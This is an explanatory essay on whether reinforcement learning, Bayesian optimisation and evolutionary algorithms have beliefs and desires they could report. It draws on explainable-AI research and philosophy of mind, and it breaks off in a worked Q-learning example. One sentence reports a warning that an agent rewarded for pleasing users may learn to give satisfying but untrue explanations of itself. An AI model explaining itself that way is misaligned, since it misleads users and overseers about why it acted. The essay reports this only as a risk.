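# Whether reinforcement learning, Bayesian optimisation and evolutionary algorithms have beliefs and desires that an agent can report

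## The claim and where it comes from

Explainable artificial intelligence is the branch of computer science that develops ways to tell people why an AI system made a particular decision. Most of its methods trace the decision to the system's inputs, such as the part of a photograph that led a program to label it "dog" or the sensor reading that made a car brake. People also ask about motives. When a household cleaning robot goes to the kitchen first, its owner might ask why it wanted to clean that room first. Sensor readings alone do not answer that question. A fitting answer would give a motive, for example that the robot's records put the most dirt in the kitchen and it aimed to remove as much dirt as possible before the battery ran down.

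Engineers can use several learning methods to build or tune such a machine. In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. Bayesian optimisation searches for the best setting of something when each test takes a lot of time, money or computation. It keeps a probabilistic estimate of how well each untested setting would do and uses it to choose the next test. An evolutionary algorithm scores a population of candidate solutions and makes new candidates by copying and varying those that scored well. It is easy to describe all three in terms of what the system "believes" and "wants", but much harder to settle whether those words refer to anything real in the machine and whether the machine could use them truthfully about itself.

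### Levels of explanation

Much of the vocabulary for this problem comes from computer scientists at two Australian universities. In *Levels of Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Human-Aligned Conversational Explanations*, Dazeley, Vamplew and colleagues (2021) sorted explanations by how much they refer to an agent's inner state. They adapted the scheme from cognitive ethology, which explains animal behaviour by the mental states that may lie behind it, and kept the vervet monkey, an animal often studied in that field, as an example.

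A vervet monkey sees a snake in the grass and gives an alarm call. If the call is automatic, the snake fully explains it. Dazeley and colleagues call this a zero-order, or reactive, explanation, which accounts for a decision by the inputs the agent has just received. Now suppose the monkey moves towards a patch of rich colour in the trees. The reactive explanation is that it saw something that could be fruit, but this doesn't explain why the sight of fruit should make a monkey move. A first-order, or disposition, explanation adds the monkey's desire for sweet fruit. Disposition explanations account for a decision by the internal state, such as a belief or desire, that motivated it. One of their examples of a question that calls for this kind of explanation is "why did you want to clean the room?"

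Higher levels of explanation involve other minds. A second-order, or social, explanation is based on what the agent takes others to think or intend, as when a vervet in a zoo sees the keeper carrying a bucket and concludes that food is coming. An Nth-order, or cultural, explanation is based on what the agent takes others to expect of it. A meta-explanation, which sits alongside all of these levels, describes how the system arrived at its explanation.

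In *Intentional systems in cognitive ethology* (1983), the philosopher Daniel Dennett used the calls of vervet monkeys to illustrate how we can describe animals by their apparent beliefs and desires without committing to any theory of the processing inside them. That processing is still hard to identify from outside. In *Function and Intention in the Calls of Non-Human Primates*, Cheney and Seyfarth (1996) described experiments in which recorded leopard alarms sent vervets up into the trees and recorded eagle alarms made them look up or run into bushes, even when there was no predator about. The calls carry information, but Cheney and Seyfarth concluded that monkeys apparently do not call in order to change what other monkeys think. Listeners extract the information for themselves. A signal can therefore be a reliable guide to the sender's state even if the sender never intended to inform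 anyone, as with a robot's status light.

The 2021 paper's definitions of belief and desire are undemanding, and neither mentions consciousness or understanding. A belief is a "truth" about the environment that the agent has learnt or been given in advance, such as a memory of where an object is after it has gone out of sight. A desire is a learnt or predefined aim to acquire or achieve something, such as a tidy room. Dazeley and colleagues note that AI researchers often use "desire" interchangeably with "objective" or "goal". Many philosophers require more than this for a belief, so neutral terms are useful. A belief-like state represents how things are and guides action accordingly. A desire-like state favours some outcomes and moves the system towards them. Both terms leave open whether the state is a real belief or desire.

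### What the authors claim about learning methods

Dazeley and colleagues briefly discuss learning methods in section 4.2 of the paper. They begin with systems that only make predictions, such as decision trees and neural networks that classify images. In their view, these systems have no motivation beyond a general need to produce a prediction, so it is fairly meaningless to ask them for a disposition explanation.

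They contrast these with approaches that have, or can use, some notion of belief or desire when reaching a decision: reinforcement learning, Bayesian optimisation, dynamic programming, belief-desire-intention agents, evolutionary algorithms, Bayesian networks and A*, a standard method for finding the shortest path. They expand on only two of these. A reinforcement learning agent searches for the best way to achieve a prescribed goal. A belief-desire-intention agent, a program that stores its beliefs and goals as explicit statements, pursues a desired outcome on the basis of predefined beliefs. They name Bayesian optimisation and evolutionary algorithms without elaborating, and do not discuss what counts as a desire in an evolutionary algorithm or who has it.

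The authors then restrict the claim, writing that many of these approaches "do not have any inbuilt knowledge or control over these beliefs ...". The approaches don't need such knowledge because they generally have a single goal, which a user or engineer has usually set. The authors conclude that a disposition explanation is "not particularly useful" in these simple systems. For example, someone who buys a robot to clean learns little from hearing that it wanted to clean.

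When a system has several objectives, explaining its behaviour may require mentioning more than the main one. The paper describes a robot that takes the long way round a room because a vase stands in the narrow part of the direct route. An onlooker sees only a detour, so the explanation has to mention the secondary objective of not breaking things. Belief-desire-intention agents could already give roughly this sort of explanation. Some kept logs of their past states and could explain that they had opened a door because they believed someone was outside. Retrieving a belief is simple when the program stores it as a statement, but learned systems seldom store their aims that way. The survey *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents* (2025) lists only six works that use machine learning to represent such an agent's desires, and attributes this to the difficulty of modelling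 symbolic knowledge in systems that do not work with symbols.

Later in the same paper, Dazeley and colleagues write that all AI systems have an implicit, built-in set of motivations, which the engineer often fixes by choosing training examples or a reward structure. By that standard an image classifier has a motivation too, although the introduction says it has none. One could reconcile the two statements by distinguishing a goal that exists only in the engineer's design from a goal that the machine itself represents. Dazeley and colleagues do not quite make this distinction, which matters because a machine can consult only a goal that it represents.

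Their reason for thinking the explanation unhelpful is that people already know the goal, and this can be tested. Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, trained four agents to play the video game *Ms. Pac-Man*, each rewarded for something different: eating dots, eating energy pills and ghosts, staying alive, or losing a life quickly. They showed 100 people a position from the game and an explanation of the agent's decision, then asked which of the four goals the agent was pursuing. Random guesses would be right 25% of the time.

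| Explanation shown | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Video of the agent acting from a similar position during training | 53.0% |
| Forecast of the agent's rewards over the next 40 time steps | 34.9% |
| Description in words of the next action | 28.7% |
| Image highlighting what most influenced the next action | 22.5% |

Participants were also often overconfident. When they saw the highlighted image, their most common answer was that the agent trying to lose a life was trying to eat dots. Each question covered a single position, so the experiment does not show what people could work out from watching an agent for an hour. The success of the video suggests that behaviour reveals goals to some extent, but people who saw it still got almost half the answers wrong with only four goals to choose from. It is fair to assume that the person who set the goal already knows it, but not that a visitor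 who meets the robot in the hallway does.

### Reinforcement learning as a backbone

Three of the same authors, Dazeley, Vamplew and Cruz, returned to the subject within the year. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Broad-XAI* (2021) proposes reinforcement learning as a "potential backbone" for systems that can explain themselves at every level, including disposition.

Their framework adapts a psychological model of how ordinary people explain behaviour. It has seven components linked by cause and effect. What the agent perceives can alter its disposition, a temporary internal condition such as a changed parameter or a safety threshold it has just passed. Disposition influences which goal the agent pursues, the goal leads to an action, and the action leads to an outcome. The other two components are other people's expectations, which can also shape the disposition, and events outside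 the agent's control, such as a slipping wheel. Explaining a behaviour means picking out a causal path through this network, and a short path is often enough.

Most explanation methods for reinforcement learning at the time covered much less ground, so the authors drew a simplified framework in which perception leads directly to action, and action to outcome. The framework omits the goal because the agent has only one, which is preset and which it cannot change, so a shift in disposition could not affect what it pursues. Where an end user does not know the goal, developers can add it to the explanation. For the cleaning robot, the simplified account would run from a dirt reading to a trip to the kitchen to a clean floor.

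Dazeley, Vamplew and Cruz also see a deeper problem. Reinforcement learning does not explicitly project the effects of its actions and tie them to a goal, so they describe an agent without a model of its environment as essentially learning a habit. People may think the robot aims for a clean kitchen when, strictly, it aims only to maximise long-term average reward. If they are right, a reply such as "I wanted the kitchen to be clean" could misdescribe the robot even when its behaviour fits the reply.

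They are nonetheless optimistic. By "introspection" they mean using an agent's own internal data to explain its behaviour, rather than observing it from outside. They hold that careful introspection would let a reinforcement learning agent identify and explain changes in its disposition. An agent with two objectives might explain that it chose one action because it was safer, although another was faster. They knew of no reinforcement learning system that explained its disposition in this way, but they did not argue that one was impossible to build.

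### The strong version

A reader could easily move from the authors' remarks to a much bolder claim, that these methods only simulate belief and desire and so cannot explain their own dispositions. The steps of the argument are as follows.

1. When a system gives a disposition explanation of its own decision, it reports the belief or desire that motivated the decision.
2. A system can report a belief or desire of its own only if it has one.
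3. A system can report one of its states only if it has access to that state.
4. Reinforcement learning, Bayesian optimisation and evolutionary algorithms only simulate beliefs and desires, and have none.
5. These methods have no access to the states that do the simulating.
6. Therefore, they cannot give disposition explanations of their own decisions.

The argument is valid and reaches its conclusion by two separate routes, so a critic has to block both. Premises 1, 2 and 4 are enough, since there is nothing to report if there are no beliefs or desires. Premises 1, 3 and 5 are also enough, since they imply that the system could not access its beliefs even if it had some.

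Dazeley and colleagues commit to neither route. They never assert premise 4, and it is false on their own definitions, because a learnt estimate of where the dirt is already qualifies as a belief. Someone with a stricter theory may still defend the premise, but they would have to argue for it. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) finds that almost all the theories of belief and desire it considers suggest that at least one kind of AI system, the agent built around a language model, can have both. Premise 5 is closer to what Dazeley and colleagues wrote, but it omits their words "many", which allows for exceptions, and "inbuilt", which leaves room for access that an engineer adds later or that training happens to produce. As for the conclusion, they judged disposition explanations to be of little use in simple systems, without calling them impossible.

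Premise 4 also matters less to the argument than its place there suggests. Suppose a philosopher persuades the owner that the robot has no real beliefs, just a stored number for each room that rises with the expected amount of dirt. If the robot went to the kitchen because the kitchen's number was the highest, it could tell the owner what she wanted to know by reporting that number. The explanation would be equally good whether or not the number counts as a belief.

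### Existence, access and report

The strong version runs together three questions that can have different answers for the same machine.

One question is whether the robot has beliefs and desires at all. Does anything in it represent the dirt in each room and guide its movements accordingly, and does anything in it favour clean floors over dirty ones? The answer depends partly on what the robot contains and partly on what counts as a belief or a desire.

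Another question is whether the system has access to the state, meaning a causal route by which its own processing can use the fact that it is in that state. The stored number for the kitchen may steer the wheels while no other part of the program records that this number alone settled the choice. People, too, are often in states they do not have access to. Ashton and Franklin (2025), in *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality*, point to habits, which philosophers of action have counted as intentional although nobody deliberates before performing them. They argue on similar grounds that a reinforcement learning agent can have intent without planning or reflecting on its choice. Their analogy shows that a lack of reflection is weak evidence against the existence of the state. It does not prove that such agents have intentions, and the account of human habit they draw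 on still ties intentional action to an intention that the person could bring to mind.

The remaining question is whether the system can report the state. A report is an output that describes a state of the system and causally depends on that state. Many outputs that sound like self-explanation fail the second condition. If a developer programs the robot to announce that it likes a tidy house, the sentence may match the robot's goal, but the robot would make the same announcement if its goal were different. Dazeley and colleagues themselves warn of a subtler failure, in which an agent whose reward depends on pleasing its user learns to give explanations that satisfy the user, whether or not they are true.

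Outside observers can also produce answers in the first person. *Intention-aware policy graphs* (Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues, 2024) describes a method for answering the question "what do you want to do now?" for agents whose workings nobody can inspect. The method records what the agent does, sorts the situations it meets into a manageable number of types, and estimates how likely the agent is to take each action in each type of situation and what tends to follow. A person then proposes desires that the agent might have, and the method measures how well its behaviour fits them. The results may be accurate and useful, but they are an observer's inferences, and the agent could have no access to its own states. To find out whether an answer is a report, one would have to change the internal state it describes and see whether the answer changes too.

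### The algorithm and the agent

In all three questions, "reinforcement learning" is ambiguous. It can mean the learning algorithm, which is the procedure that changes a system, or the trained agent, which is the network or rule that the procedure produces and that then acts in the world. Dazeley and colleagues write of "approaches", a word that covers both.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes training in reinforcement learning as a search through possible policies, the rules that map situations to actions, using a reward function. Ashton and Franklin add that the reward comes from outside the agent and that the policy stays fixed once learning has finished, so from then on the agent in effect looks up what to do. A robot delivered to a customer's home may therefore contain no reward function, and any desire it has must lie in the policy that the reward helped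 to shape.

In Bayesian optimisation, by contrast, there is often no separate agent to question. The procedure itself holds the estimate and selects the next test, and its final output may be only a setting, such as the best speed for the robot's brushes. In an evolutionary algorithm, the procedure holds the scores. A candidate that survives a thousand rounds of selection need not contain any trace of its scores, although if it is a program that controls a robot, it may have belief-like states of its own.

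Premise 5 could be about the learning algorithm or the trained agent. If it is about the algorithm, anyone can check it by reading the code, and for the standard versions it is largely true that no part of the program is there to describe the program's own aims. If it is about the trained agent, reading the code is not enough to check it, because two robots trained by the same algorithm may have learnt different things.

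## What it takes to have a belief or a desire

Premise 4 of the strong version is that the three learning methods only simulate beliefs and desires. Checking it requires first saying what a real belief is, and philosophers have given several incompatible answers. These answers mostly agree about people but disagree about simple machines, for which the usual example is the thermostat. In an old-fashioned thermostat, a metal strip bends as the room cools until it closes a switch that starts the boiler. As the room warms, the strip straightens and the boiler stops.

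John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, wrote in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979) that even thermostats "can be said to have beliefs". He held that ascribing a belief to a machine is legitimate when it expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person, and useful when it helps someone to understand, predict or repair the machine. The philosopher John Searle replied in *Minds, brains, and programs* (1980) that the study of the mind starts from the fact that people have beliefs and thermostats don't, so any theory that denies this is false. He admitted that he was asserting this without argument.

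### Two meanings of "disposition"

Dazeley and colleagues use "disposition" for the state behind a decision, but in philosophy the word means a standing tendency. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Belief* (2006) gives the example of salt, which has the disposition to dissolve even when it is sitting in a dry jar and nothing is happening to it.

In *Intelligent capacities in artificial systems*, Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Victoria McGeer apply this second sense to AI. They call a vase fragile if one can expect it to break in a certain range of conditions, even if it never does. Tendencies vary in strength, meaning how reliably they appear in the right conditions, and in robustness, meaning how wide that range of conditions is. A dog that sits every time its owner tells it to but ignores everyone else has a strong tendency to sit on command, but not a very robust one.

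The cleaning robot shows how the two senses of "disposition" differ. Suppose it goes to the kitchen first on most mornings. That tendency is a disposition in the philosophers' sense, and the robot has it even while sitting on its charger. The stored dirt estimate, rather than the tendency, explains today's trip. Kasirzadeh and McGeer expect every such tendency to have a structural cause, just as a vase is fragile because of its molecules. The 2021 paper uses "disposition" for something closer to that underlying cause than to the tendency.

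Kasirzadeh and McGeer also argue that reinforcement learning gives a system more than fragile abilities. A chess program with hand-written rules will keep losing to the same strategy because it can't learn from its losses. A reinforcement learning system acquires its abilities through feedback, as a dog learns to sit, so they credit it with abilities of the kind that agents have. They call these abilities "blended" because they differ from human ones in how the system acquires and keeps them, and in how reliable and adaptable they are.

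This doesn't settle whether the system has desires. Kasirzadeh and McGeer define practice as *intentionally* attempting something and adjusting to the result, so anyone who calls trial and error "practice" has already assumed that the system has an intention. A robot that stops learning when it leaves the factory is also a difficult case, because its fixed policy neither fades nor improves, whereas a dog forgets how to sit if nobody asks it to.

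### Belief as representation

Most contemporary philosophers of mind think that believing something involves having an inner representation of it, but they disagree about what kind. Jerry Fodor held that it is a sentence in an internal "language of thought", which the mind can use to draw conclusions and work out how to get what it wants. In *AI Wellbeing*, Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini quote his three conditions for beliefs and desires. Beliefs must be capable of being true or false, and desires of being satisfied or unsatisfied. Both must have causal powers, and the generalisations of common-sense psychology must be largely true of them.

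A thermostat could perhaps meet the first two conditions. The bend in its metal strip is right or wrong about the temperature, and it moves the switch. But a thermostat draws no conclusions, and we ordinarily expect a believer to draw the obvious ones.

Fodor posited inner sentences mainly because thoughts have parts that the mind can recombine. Someone who can think that the cat chased the dog can normally also think that the dog chased the cat. Trained neural networks seldom contain anything like a sentence, but this need not mean that they lack beliefs. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some philosophers hold that beliefs are more like maps, whose elements can also be rearranged, and others, including Nicholas Shea, have suggested that networks represent things without any language-like structure. The map view suits the cleaning robot well, because when the robot moves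 the sofa on its floor plan, the distances from the sofa to every wall change at once, with no further inference.

Fred Dretske argued that an inner state is a representation because of its function. A system represents that something is the case if one of its parts has the function of entering a certain state only when that thing is the case, and the part is in that state. For example, some marine bacteria contain tiny magnets that line up with the Earth's magnetic field. In the northern hemisphere the field points downwards, so the magnets steer the bacteria away from surface water, where the oxygen is toxic to them. The magnets therefore have the function of indicating where there is little oxygen. Dretske denied that the bacteria have beliefs, because he thought beliefs require an integrated set of such indicators, acquired partly through associative learning and ready to guide behaviour.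 He thought that how rich the set must be was largely a question of terminology.

A thermostat meets this standard less well than a bacterium does. It has only one indicator, it learns nothing, and a manufacturer gave that indicator its function. A trained robot may meet the standard much better, because learning gave its inner states their functions.

Spurrett, in *The Priority of Preferences in the Evolution of Minds*, adopts Kim Sterelny's account of the difference between an indicator and a belief. In Sterelny's starting example, a single cue triggers a single response: hairs on a cockroach's head detect gusts of air and set it running, which works because enough of those gusts come from predators. A state becomes belief-like, or in Sterelny's term a "decoupled representation", when it draws on several sources of information and can contribute to more than one kind of behaviour. The robot's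 dirt estimate would be decoupled if it could send the robot to the kitchen under one goal and keep it out under another.

In *Understanding Artificial Agency*, Dung adopts a similar but stricter test from Albert Newen and Tobias Starzak. A system's informational states must combine with one another and with different motives, have some internal structure, and change in response to new evidence. A thermostat would fail because its strip responds to new temperatures in only one way. Dung thinks it conceivable that some current or near-future reinforcement learning systems could pass.

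### Belief as a pattern of behaviour

Dispositionalists, by contrast, think that having a belief consists in being disposed to act and react in certain ways, and that what is stored in the head matters only insofar as it produces this pattern. In *Dispositionalism vs. Representationalism* (2022), Eric Schwitzgebel uses the belief that there is beer in the fridge. To believe this is to be disposed to act and react as people with that belief typically do, for instance by going to the fridge if one wants a beer and feeling surprised if it is empty. In *Dispositionalism, Yay! Representationalism, Boo!*, he bluntly objects that representationalism is committed to a cartoon sketch of the mind's inner workings.

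Something can match the pattern to a degree, because the pattern has many parts. Schwitzgebel, in *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief*, counts it as a strength of his account that it allows for cases in which it is not quite right either to say that a person believes something or to deny it. He includes dispositions to feel as well as to act and infer, so a machine without experiences could be a borderline case at best. A thermostat is hardly even that, because it shares only one disposition with a person who believes that the room is cold, which is to turn on the heating. It lacks all the others, such as fetching a jumper, complaining, or doubting the reading if everybody else is sweating.

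Daniel Dennett's account counts more things as believers. *True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) distinguishes three ways of predicting what something will do. The first is to apply the laws of physics to its material. The second is to assume that it will work as designed, which is how most people predict an alarm clock. The third, the "intentional stance", is to treat it as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want given its situation, and predict that it will act accordingly. To be a believer, on this account, is just to be something whose behaviour the intentional stance predicts reliably and in quantity.

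Dennett does not attribute beliefs and desires to everything that can be described as a rational agent. He notes that a lectern behaves exactly like a rational agent that wants to stay where it is, but he excludes it because describing it that way gives us no predictive power that we lacked before. The thermostat is a harder case, and there he points to how loosely its states are tied to their subject matter. The same device, connected to a different sensor and switch, will regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train, so its state is hardly about heat at all.

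The thermostat could also be made to see when occupants are shivering, hear their complaints, use geography to expect cold in Winnipeg in December, and buy its own fuel from the cheapest dealer. Each addition makes it harder to move the device to another job without rebuilding it, and more natural to say that its states are about the temperature of the room it heats. Dennett's criterion refers only to behaviour, but in practice a machine needs a complex internal structure to meet it.

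Jonathan Bennett proposes a sharper test in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*. Explaining behaviour by belief and desire is justified when it unifies cases that no single mechanism unifies. An animal looks for food in many ways and in response to many different sights and smells, and no single chemical process is common to just those cases. What they share is that the animal wants food and does what it thinks will get it. A thermostat fails the test because a single mechanism covers everything it does. This seems a better test than predictive success alone, since a person who knows nothing about boilers might find it convenient to say that the thermostat wants the room warm, and that person's ignorance shouldn't count as evidence that the thermostat has a mind. Dennett himself insists that whether the intentional stance works is an objective matter.

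Donald Davidson, the other leading interpretationist, required much more. On his view, a believer is something whose behaviour an interpreter could in principle understand as language, by working out together what it means, believes and wants. By this standard, a thermostat has no beliefs, and neither does a cleaning robot without speech, however detailed its floor plan.

### What counts as a desire

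The most widely held theory of desire is motivational. In Robert Stalnaker's version, which Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini quote, to desire something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to bring it about if one's beliefs were true. He defines belief as a disposition to act in ways that would tend to satisfy one's desires if the belief were true. He defines each in terms of the other because beliefs and desires produce action together. Someone who thinks it is raining, for example, takes an umbrella only if she also wants to stay dry.

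The thermostat easily meets the theory's conditions for having a desire, because it acts in ways that bring the room to 20 degrees, provided its strip registers the temperature correctly. Critics think this shows how little the theory requires. Warren Quinn imagined being in a state that disposes him to turn on any radio he sees turned off, even though he doesn't want to hear anything and the radios have no appeal for him. Many philosophers find it hard to call that a desire in any sense that matters, and the thermostat's relation to 20 degrees looks rather similar.

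In 2004 Timothy Schroeder proposed a reward theory of desire, in opposition to what he called the standard theory. On his theory, to want an outcome is to treat it as a reward, which means that perceiving or thinking that it has happened drives learning that strengthens whatever led to it. Action and pleasure are usual effects of desire but do not define it, so the theory can cover wishes that nobody can act on, such as a fan's wish for a distant team to win. A thermostat has no desires on this view because it never learns. For a machine to have a desire, it would need to represent the outcome, and that representation would have to drive its learning, so a number fed in by an engineer's program may not be enough.

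A third theory holds that to desire something is to be disposed to take pleasure when it seems to be the case. On this theory, a machine that cannot feel has no desires.

The thermostat and a person also differ in how outcomes guide their actions. Dung counts a system as minimally goal-directed if it aims for some state in many different situations and keeps to it when disturbed. Following Patrick Butlin's work on agency in reinforcement learning, he also distinguishes habits from goal-directed control. Habits attach values directly to actions, so a system acting from habit can favour good outcomes without representing them, whereas goal-directed control works out an action's value from its likely outcomes.

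Under Stalnaker's definitions, a machine could not have beliefs without desires, or desires without beliefs. Spurrett argues that a creature already has a minimal desire if it ranks its available actions given the situation it detects, and that this ranking can improve its behaviour without any decoupled representation of the world. If he is right, it makes sense to ask separately whether each learning method has beliefs and whether it has desires.

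### Simulating a mind and having one

On several of these accounts, a machine could have beliefs in the full sense. Searle's paper contains the best-known argument that no program could give a machine beliefs. He imagines himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing, which he cannot read, and an English rulebook that tells him which symbols to hand out in response to others. Unknown to him, the people outside call one batch a story and another batch questions about it. With good enough rules, his answers are as good as a native speaker's, yet he understands nothing. A computer running the same program has nothing that he lacks, so it understands nothing either. Searle argues that a program handles symbols by their shape, which does not give them meaning, and that to think otherwise is to confuse simulation with duplication, as if a computer simulation of a rainstorm could make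 someone wet.

Whether the comparison with rain holds depends on what sort of thing a belief is. Rain is water, and a program that reproduces only its pattern leaves the water out. But a device is a hard drive because it stores what the computer sends and returns it on request, whether it uses magnetic tape or lasers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses this example to explain functionalism, the view that what makes something a belief or a pain is its causal relations to inputs, behaviour and other mental states. If functionalism is right, a working copy of a belief's causal role is itself a belief, just as a program that stores and returns files for a computer is real storage. Searle grants that his desk adding machine has "calculating capacities", so he accepts that some abilities survive being copied.

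Combining functionalism with Dretske's account creates a complication, because two states could play the same causal role today but differ in their functions if only one of them came about through learning. If an engineer typed into one robot the exact numbers that another had learnt, the two would behave identically. By a strict historical standard, however, the copy would represent nothing, at least initially. Most people would probably find that hard to accept, and some functionalists avoid it by denying that history matters.

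Searle answers that a copy of the role would still lack meaning of its own, because a computer's symbols have meaning only in the minds of the people who program and use it. The "4" on an adding machine, for example, means four only to the accountant. Philosophers call this derived meaning, and contrast it with the original meaning of a person's thoughts. An obvious response is to put the computer in a robot with a camera and limbs, so that its symbols connect with the things they are supposed to be about. Searle replies by imagining the room inside the robot's head, where he would still shuffle symbols by the rulebook without knowing that some come from a camera and others move the legs.

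But the fact that the man inside the robot understands nothing doesn't show that the robot understands nothing. Critics made the same point about the original room, arguing that the understanding belongs to the whole system, of which the man is one part. Searle replied that he could memorise the rulebook and do all the work in his head, so that the whole system was inside him, and he still wouldn't know a word of Chinese. Whether this reply succeeds depends on whether a person could contain a system that understands something he doesn't, an idea that Searle, unlike his critics, finds absurd.

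Dretske's account gives a more direct reply, because it explains where original meaning comes from. Searle's example was a program by Roger Schank that answered questions about restaurant stories, using general information about restaurants that people had put into it. But a network can develop, over thousands of trials, an internal quantity that rises with the dirt in a room and steers the robot accordingly. No programmer has assigned that quantity its meaning, so the claim that the meaning is only in the programmer's mind fits this case badly.

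This would not persuade Searle, who says that nothing in his argument depends on the details of the program. But that also makes his argument poor support for premise 4. If it works, it works against all software, including belief-desire-intention agents, so it gives no reason to single out reinforcement learning, Bayesian optimisation and evolutionary algorithms.

The premise's use of the word "simulate" is also odd. A weather program simulates a storm because its numbers describe a real or possible storm. The cleaning robot's dirt estimate sends the robot to the kitchen, rather than describing another robot's opinion of the kitchen. There may be good reasons to deny that the estimate is a belief, but "simulated belief" describes its role poorly.

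### Is it only an algorithm?

A simpler objection than the Chinese room argument is that engineers can describe everything the robot does as arithmetic on stored numbers, so there seems to be nothing left for beliefs and desires to explain.

The same reasoning would also rule out human minds. McCarthy points out that computers are built in layers. Transistors make up logic circuits, circuits carry out machine instructions, and instructions run programs in languages that hide all of this from the programmer. A true description of one layer doesn't make the description of the layer above it false. People have layers too. List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, treats being an agent with beliefs and desires as one condition of free will, and cites Dennett's observation that a human being consists of trillions of cells, each of them a mindless mechanism.

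Dennett adds that a description at the lower level can leave out something real. He imagines Martians who predict everything on Earth from the motion of particles, including each movement of a stockbroker's finger as he telephones an order for 500 shares. They would still miss a real pattern if they didn't see that countless other movements would have placed the same order, with the same effect on the market. Even Searle accepts that people can be described as running programs and still think; he denies only that running a program is enough for thinking.

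The reply from levels removes a bad objection to ascribing beliefs to a machine, but it gives no reason to ascribe them, because not everything has a mental level worth describing. Ascribing beliefs to a thermostat adds nothing to an account of its strip and switch. With a larger system it may add a good deal, even for someone who has the complete program. McCarthy notes that the machine's current state may be hard to observe directly, that a simulation may take far too long to run, and that a fault may be easiest to find by treating it as a false belief. He also warns that the mental level is always incomplete. We can work out what a program will do from its variables without looking at the circuits, but we can't fully predict its behaviour from beliefs and goals alone.

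He also observes that the machines people had found useful to build rarely had beliefs about beliefs, although a program would need them to reason about what it didn't know. This matters for self-explanation because a machine without them has beliefs but no access to them.

### Language agents and the accounts

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini test the accounts on language agents, which suit them unusually well. A language agent combines a large language model with files that record, in ordinary sentences, what the agent has observed, what it wants and what it plans to do. Their main example is a group of these agents in a simulated town called Smallville. One agent began with the goal of holding a Valentine's Day party, and it invited the other residents and asked what they would like to do there.

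The agents behave as dispositionalism requires, if feelings are set aside, and an interpretationist can make little sense of their conversations without attributing the goal to them. They satisfy Fodor's three conditions almost literally, since their memory contains sentences that can be true or false and that steer what they do. As Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini put it, the agents' language of thought is English. They accept that Schwitzgebel's full account would make the agents borderline cases if the agents feel nothing, and that a theory that defined belief by the particular organisation of the human mind might exclude them.

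The result carries over only partly to other machines. The designers of language agents built common-sense psychology into the architecture, so accounts drawn from it unsurprisingly fit these agents. None of the three learning methods has a component explicitly labelled "desires". Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini remark in passing that, on Stalnaker's theory, a simple reinforcement learning agent could have beliefs if it responded to changes in its surroundings in ways that promoted its goals. They are more cautious about self-driving cars, which they consider much less like people than language agents are.

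They also suggest that complex behaviour is not enough for a mind if someone else's thoughts about each movement explain that movement, as a puppeteer's do for a marionette. This restriction does not exclude the cleaning robot, because its engineer chose what to reward but had no thoughts about this morning's trip to the kitchen.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think the question matters because of its link to wellbeing. On one leading theory, a life goes well to the extent that its owner's desires are satisfied, so a machine with desires could be better or worse off. They argue that this could be true even of a machine without consciousness, since on most theories desires do not depend on consciousness, and a person's desire can be satisfied while they are asleep. They do not claim to have proved that any machine has wellbeing, but they think the possibility is serious enough that people should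 be very cautious in how they treat such systems. The step from desire to wellbeing can be disputed, since some who accept the theory count only genuine attraction to a thing, which would exclude Quinn's radios and very likely the thermostat.

### Conditions to check

All three learning methods, in their standard forms, fare the same on some of the requirements above. None uses the interpretable language that Davidson requires, nobody has shown that any of them feels anything, and Searle's argument applies equally to every program. The methods can differ on the conditions below, where the thermostat serves as a baseline.

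| Condition | Thermostat |
|---|---|
| **Tracking:** learning has given some state the job of varying with a feature of the world | No, the manufacturer gave it the job |
| **Control:** changing that state alone would change what the system does | Yes |
| **Decoupling:** the same state can serve different actions or different goals | No |
| **Revision:** the system combines new evidence with old and corrects the state | No, it registers only the present temperature |
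| **Motivation:** the system moves towards some outcome from varied starting points and despite disturbances | Yes, but in only one way |
| **Reward:** the system's own representation of the outcome drives its learning | No |
| **Explanatory gain:** beliefs and desires unify or predict behaviour better than the mechanism does | No |

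## Reinforcement learning: rewards, values and models

A thermostat meets two of those seven conditions, control and a narrow kind of motivation. A reinforcement learning agent can meet more, but how many depends on which parts one examines and whether the agent is still learning.

At each step of reinforcement learning, the agent receives a description of its situation, called the state, and chooses an action. The environment then returns the next state and a number called the reward. Because the action affects which state comes next, an action that brings no reward now may lead to a large one later. The agent's task is to find a policy that collects as much reward as possible over the whole run, with later rewards usually counting for less than earlier ones.

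### The Q-learning update

Q-learning, a widely used algorithm of this kind, keeps one number for every pair of state and action. The number Q(s, a) estimates how much reward will follow in total if the agent takes action a in state s and then always picks the action with the highest estimate. After each step the algorithm changes one of these numbers by the following rule:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α × [ r + γ × max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

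| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| s, a | The state the agent was in and the action it took |
| r | The reward that followed |
| s′ | The state that the action led to |
| max Q(s′, a′) | The highest estimate for any action a′ available in s′ |
| γ, the discount factor | How much a reward counts if it comes one step later (between 0 and 1) |
| α, the learning rate | How far the old estimate moves towards the new one (between 0 and 1) |

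The part in square brackets is the temporal-difference error, the gap between what the agent expected before the step and what it expects after it. Julia Haas, in *Reinforcement learning*, illustrates this with an example from the computer scientist Richard Sutton. On Monday a forecaster gives Saturday a 90% chance of rain, and on Tuesday she lowers it to 60%. She can learn from this before Saturday, because Tuesday's forecast suggests that Monday's was too high.

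Suppose the cleaning robot starts at the far end of a corridor two squares long, with the kitchen at the other end. On each square it can move forward or stay. Entering the kitchen earns a reward of 1 and ends the trip. Nothing else earns a reward. The learning rate is 0.5, the discount factor is 0.9, and every estimate starts at 0.

| Trip | Moving forward from the far square | Moving forward from the near square |
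|---|---|---|
| First | 0 + 0.5 × [0 + 0.9 × 0 − 0] = 0 | 0 + 0.5 × [1 + 0.9 × 0 − 0] = 0.5 |
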